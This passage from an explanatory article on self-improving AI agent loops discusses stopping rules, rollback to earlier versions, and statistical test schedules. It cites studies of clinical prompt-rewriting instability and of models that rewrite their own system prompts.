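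A harder problem is that few real loops produce only worthwhile candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten gains 5 points and the other nine lose 1 point each. Candidates then lose 0.4 points on average, so the bets will tend to grow until the loop stops. But a good gate would reject the nine and keep the one, so continuing could be well worthwhile. Hu and Tang's finding that most later rewrites brought no improvement suggests that this situation is common. If the incumbent got a high score by luck on tasks that are reused, the loop is further biased towards stopping.

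### When the last version is not the best

A loop can get worse as it goes on, so deciding when to stop is separate from choosing which version to keep. Cagan, Fard and colleagues studied a system called Pythia, which rewrites prompts for finding symptoms in patients' notes, in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026). They used 200 notes for development and another 200 for validation, and ran seven iterations for each of three symptoms. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 combines the share of real cases the system finds with the share of flagged notes that are real cases.

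| Symptom | Share of notes | First iteration | Last iteration | Best iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

For brain fog, the share of real cases found swung between 0% and 100%. Edits that reduced false alarms made the system miss real cases, and edits that corrected this brought the false alarms back. In two iterations the system found no real cases but still classified at least 95% of notes correctly, because nearly all notes are negative.

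Scores fell by 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath. Shortness of breath is the most common of the three, so the drops don't follow the pattern Cagan and colleagues describe, in which rarer symptoms suffer more damage. The small number of cases may explain much of the drop for brain fog. It appears in 3% of notes, so a set of 200 contains about six real cases. If a prompt finds half of all cases, its measured rate on six has a standard error of about 20 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 real cases, or about 3,300 randomly chosen notes. When failures are rare, a developer should count the relevant cases rather than the total number of tasks.

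Pythia already had a form of rollback. If a prompt scored lower on the development notes than the one before, the next edit started from the earlier prompt. This didn't prevent the swings on validation notes, and neither did a guiding agent that told the system to change direction whenever results failed to improve. With the guiding agent, the best F1 for brain fog was 0.47 on development notes but 0.00 on validation notes. The paper reports that oscillations on the development notes became smaller and overfitting got worse, although Massachusetts General Hospital's summary for general readers, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), attributes the failure to stronger oscillations.

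A simpler method worked better. After all seven iterations, a selector chose the prompt with the highest development score. This avoided the worst collapses, though it missed the best prompt for brain fog. It chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so the other six used compute without improving the chosen prompt. The study supports keeping every version and choosing among them afterwards, but it covered only three symptoms and one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is too few to show how often loops are unstable.

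### Models that decide when to stop

A loop could also leave the decision to the model. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 an empty system prompt and tools to rewrite it, test it in conversations, and either commit the change or declare the work finished. Each model had nine runs, usually limited to 20 versions. In three runs it could do what it liked, in three it was told to make itself happier, and in three it was told to make itself better by its own definition.

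To check the changes from the "better" runs, Stroganov generated new answers with the old and new prompts for a sample of commits. The same model then judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, stopped in two of nine runs but was no longer available for this check.

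| Model | Runs in which it stopped | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o kept rewording its prompt with no detectable effect on its answers. When Stroganov extended one of its runs, it reached 101 versions without stopping. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse. The Claude models stopped early and rejected about 70% of their own drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. But most of the Claude models' wins came from their first commit. They made only six later changes in the "better" runs, of which two were better, two were worse and two made no clear difference.

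Stopping early therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell when improvement has ended. Stroganov searched all 631 commit explanations, evaluation notes and stopping declarations from these runs and found none in which the model treated its own test results as subject to chance. Newer models may do better. The experiment also had no external measure of success, so it provides little evidence about loops with graded tasks. Still, people running loops with such tasks have little reason to rely on the model's opinion instead of a written stopping rule.

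### A schedule in numbers

Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks and has 20,000 left to do. The developer wants to find gains of at least 3 percentage points, expects the versions to get different results on about 15% of tasks, and estimates that 50 runs cost as much as one solved task is worth. All testing takes place on copies before release.

In each round, the proposer writes four candidates. Three address recent failures, and one tries a different approach or retries a rejected edit. The loop runs all four and the incumbent on the same 200 screening tasks, for a total of 1,000 runs, an expense equivalent to 20 solved tasks. The best candidate then goes to a confirmation test on tasks that the proposer has never seen. The developer allows at most five such tests and a 5% chance of any false commit across them, so each test can have at most a 1% chance of a false commit. At that limit,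 a test with 80% power needs about 1,670 tasks, or 3,340 runs, which is equivalent to 67 solved tasks. A full round is therefore equivalent to about 87 solved tasks.

A confirmed gain of 3 points adds 600 solved tasks over the next 20,000. Counting only its immediate result, another round is worthwhile if its chance of producing a confirmed gain of that size is above 87/600, or about 14%. The chance must be above 29% with 10,000 tasks left, and above 58% with 5,000. Below about 3,600 tasks, a round isn't worthwhile even if the candidate is certain to be 3 points better, because the test would miss the improvement one time in five.

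The developer can turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose there is an even chance that the proposer can still find 3-point gains, and that if it can, 40% of rounds will confirm one. The chance of success in the first round is then 20%. It falls to 15% after one failed round, which is just enough to continue, and to 11% after two, so the loop stops. By then it has used up the equivalent of 174 solved tasks, or 1.7% of the 10,000 that the agent would solve anyway.

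If a candidate passes, the loop commits it and saves the old version with its tools and memory. The loop also needs new reference data. The old version failed about 100 of the 200 screening tasks. A candidate that wins 9% of tasks and loses 6% solves 18 of those and fails 12 that the old version solved, so the old list of failures is wrong for 30 tasks. The winner's curse has probably inflated the candidate's own screening results, so the loop runs the new version on the 200 tasks again, which means four fewer tasks solved.

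After release, the agent can send 5% of its next 4,000 tasks to the old version as a check. If the new version is 3 percentage points better, the agent will solve about six fewer tasks as a result. The comparison would reliably detect only a drop of about 9 points or more, so it protects against serious failures but not slow decline.

The same schedule isn't worthwhile for an agent with 2,000 tasks ahead, since a round means forgoing 87 solved tasks and a 3-point gain would add at most 60. Such an agent should look only for large improvements, which take few tasks to confirm. A candidate that wins 25% of tasks and loses 5% needs only about 73 paired tasks, even with the 1% limit, and would solve 400 more tasks.

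### Conditions for a safe schedule

The schedule depends on seven conditions, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

| Condition | Proved | Supported by experiment | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks represent future work | A test's guarantee covers only the mix of tasks it samples | Shortcuts on LiveMath worked on new questions of the same kind but not on others | Which tasks the agent will face |
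| Enough pairs to detect the smallest useful gain | The required number follows from the gain, the share of disagreements and the error limits | Gates with 40 tasks missed most real improvements | What counts as a useful gain |
| A limit on errors over the run | Wu and colleagues bound the chance of any false commit | Strict gates made fewer false commits but did not always produce better agents | How much harm a false commit would do |
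| Fresh reference data after each commit | Cai and colleagues require it for their guarantee of cumulative gains | No direct test of this condition alone | How much to rerun |
| Planned trials of alternatives | Greedy choice among fixed versions can lock in a worse one permanently | Post-training agents rarely changed strategy unless told to | How many trials to spend on unpromising ideas |
| A recoverable earlier version | No general proof that it improves results | Cagan and colleagues avoided collapse by choosing among saved prompts | When a decline justifies going back |
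| A stopping rule | Yin and colleagues bound the average time to a false alarm if all candidates are worthwhile | Early stopping saved 48% to 93% of tokens, with small changes in accuracy | The smallest gain that justifies another round |
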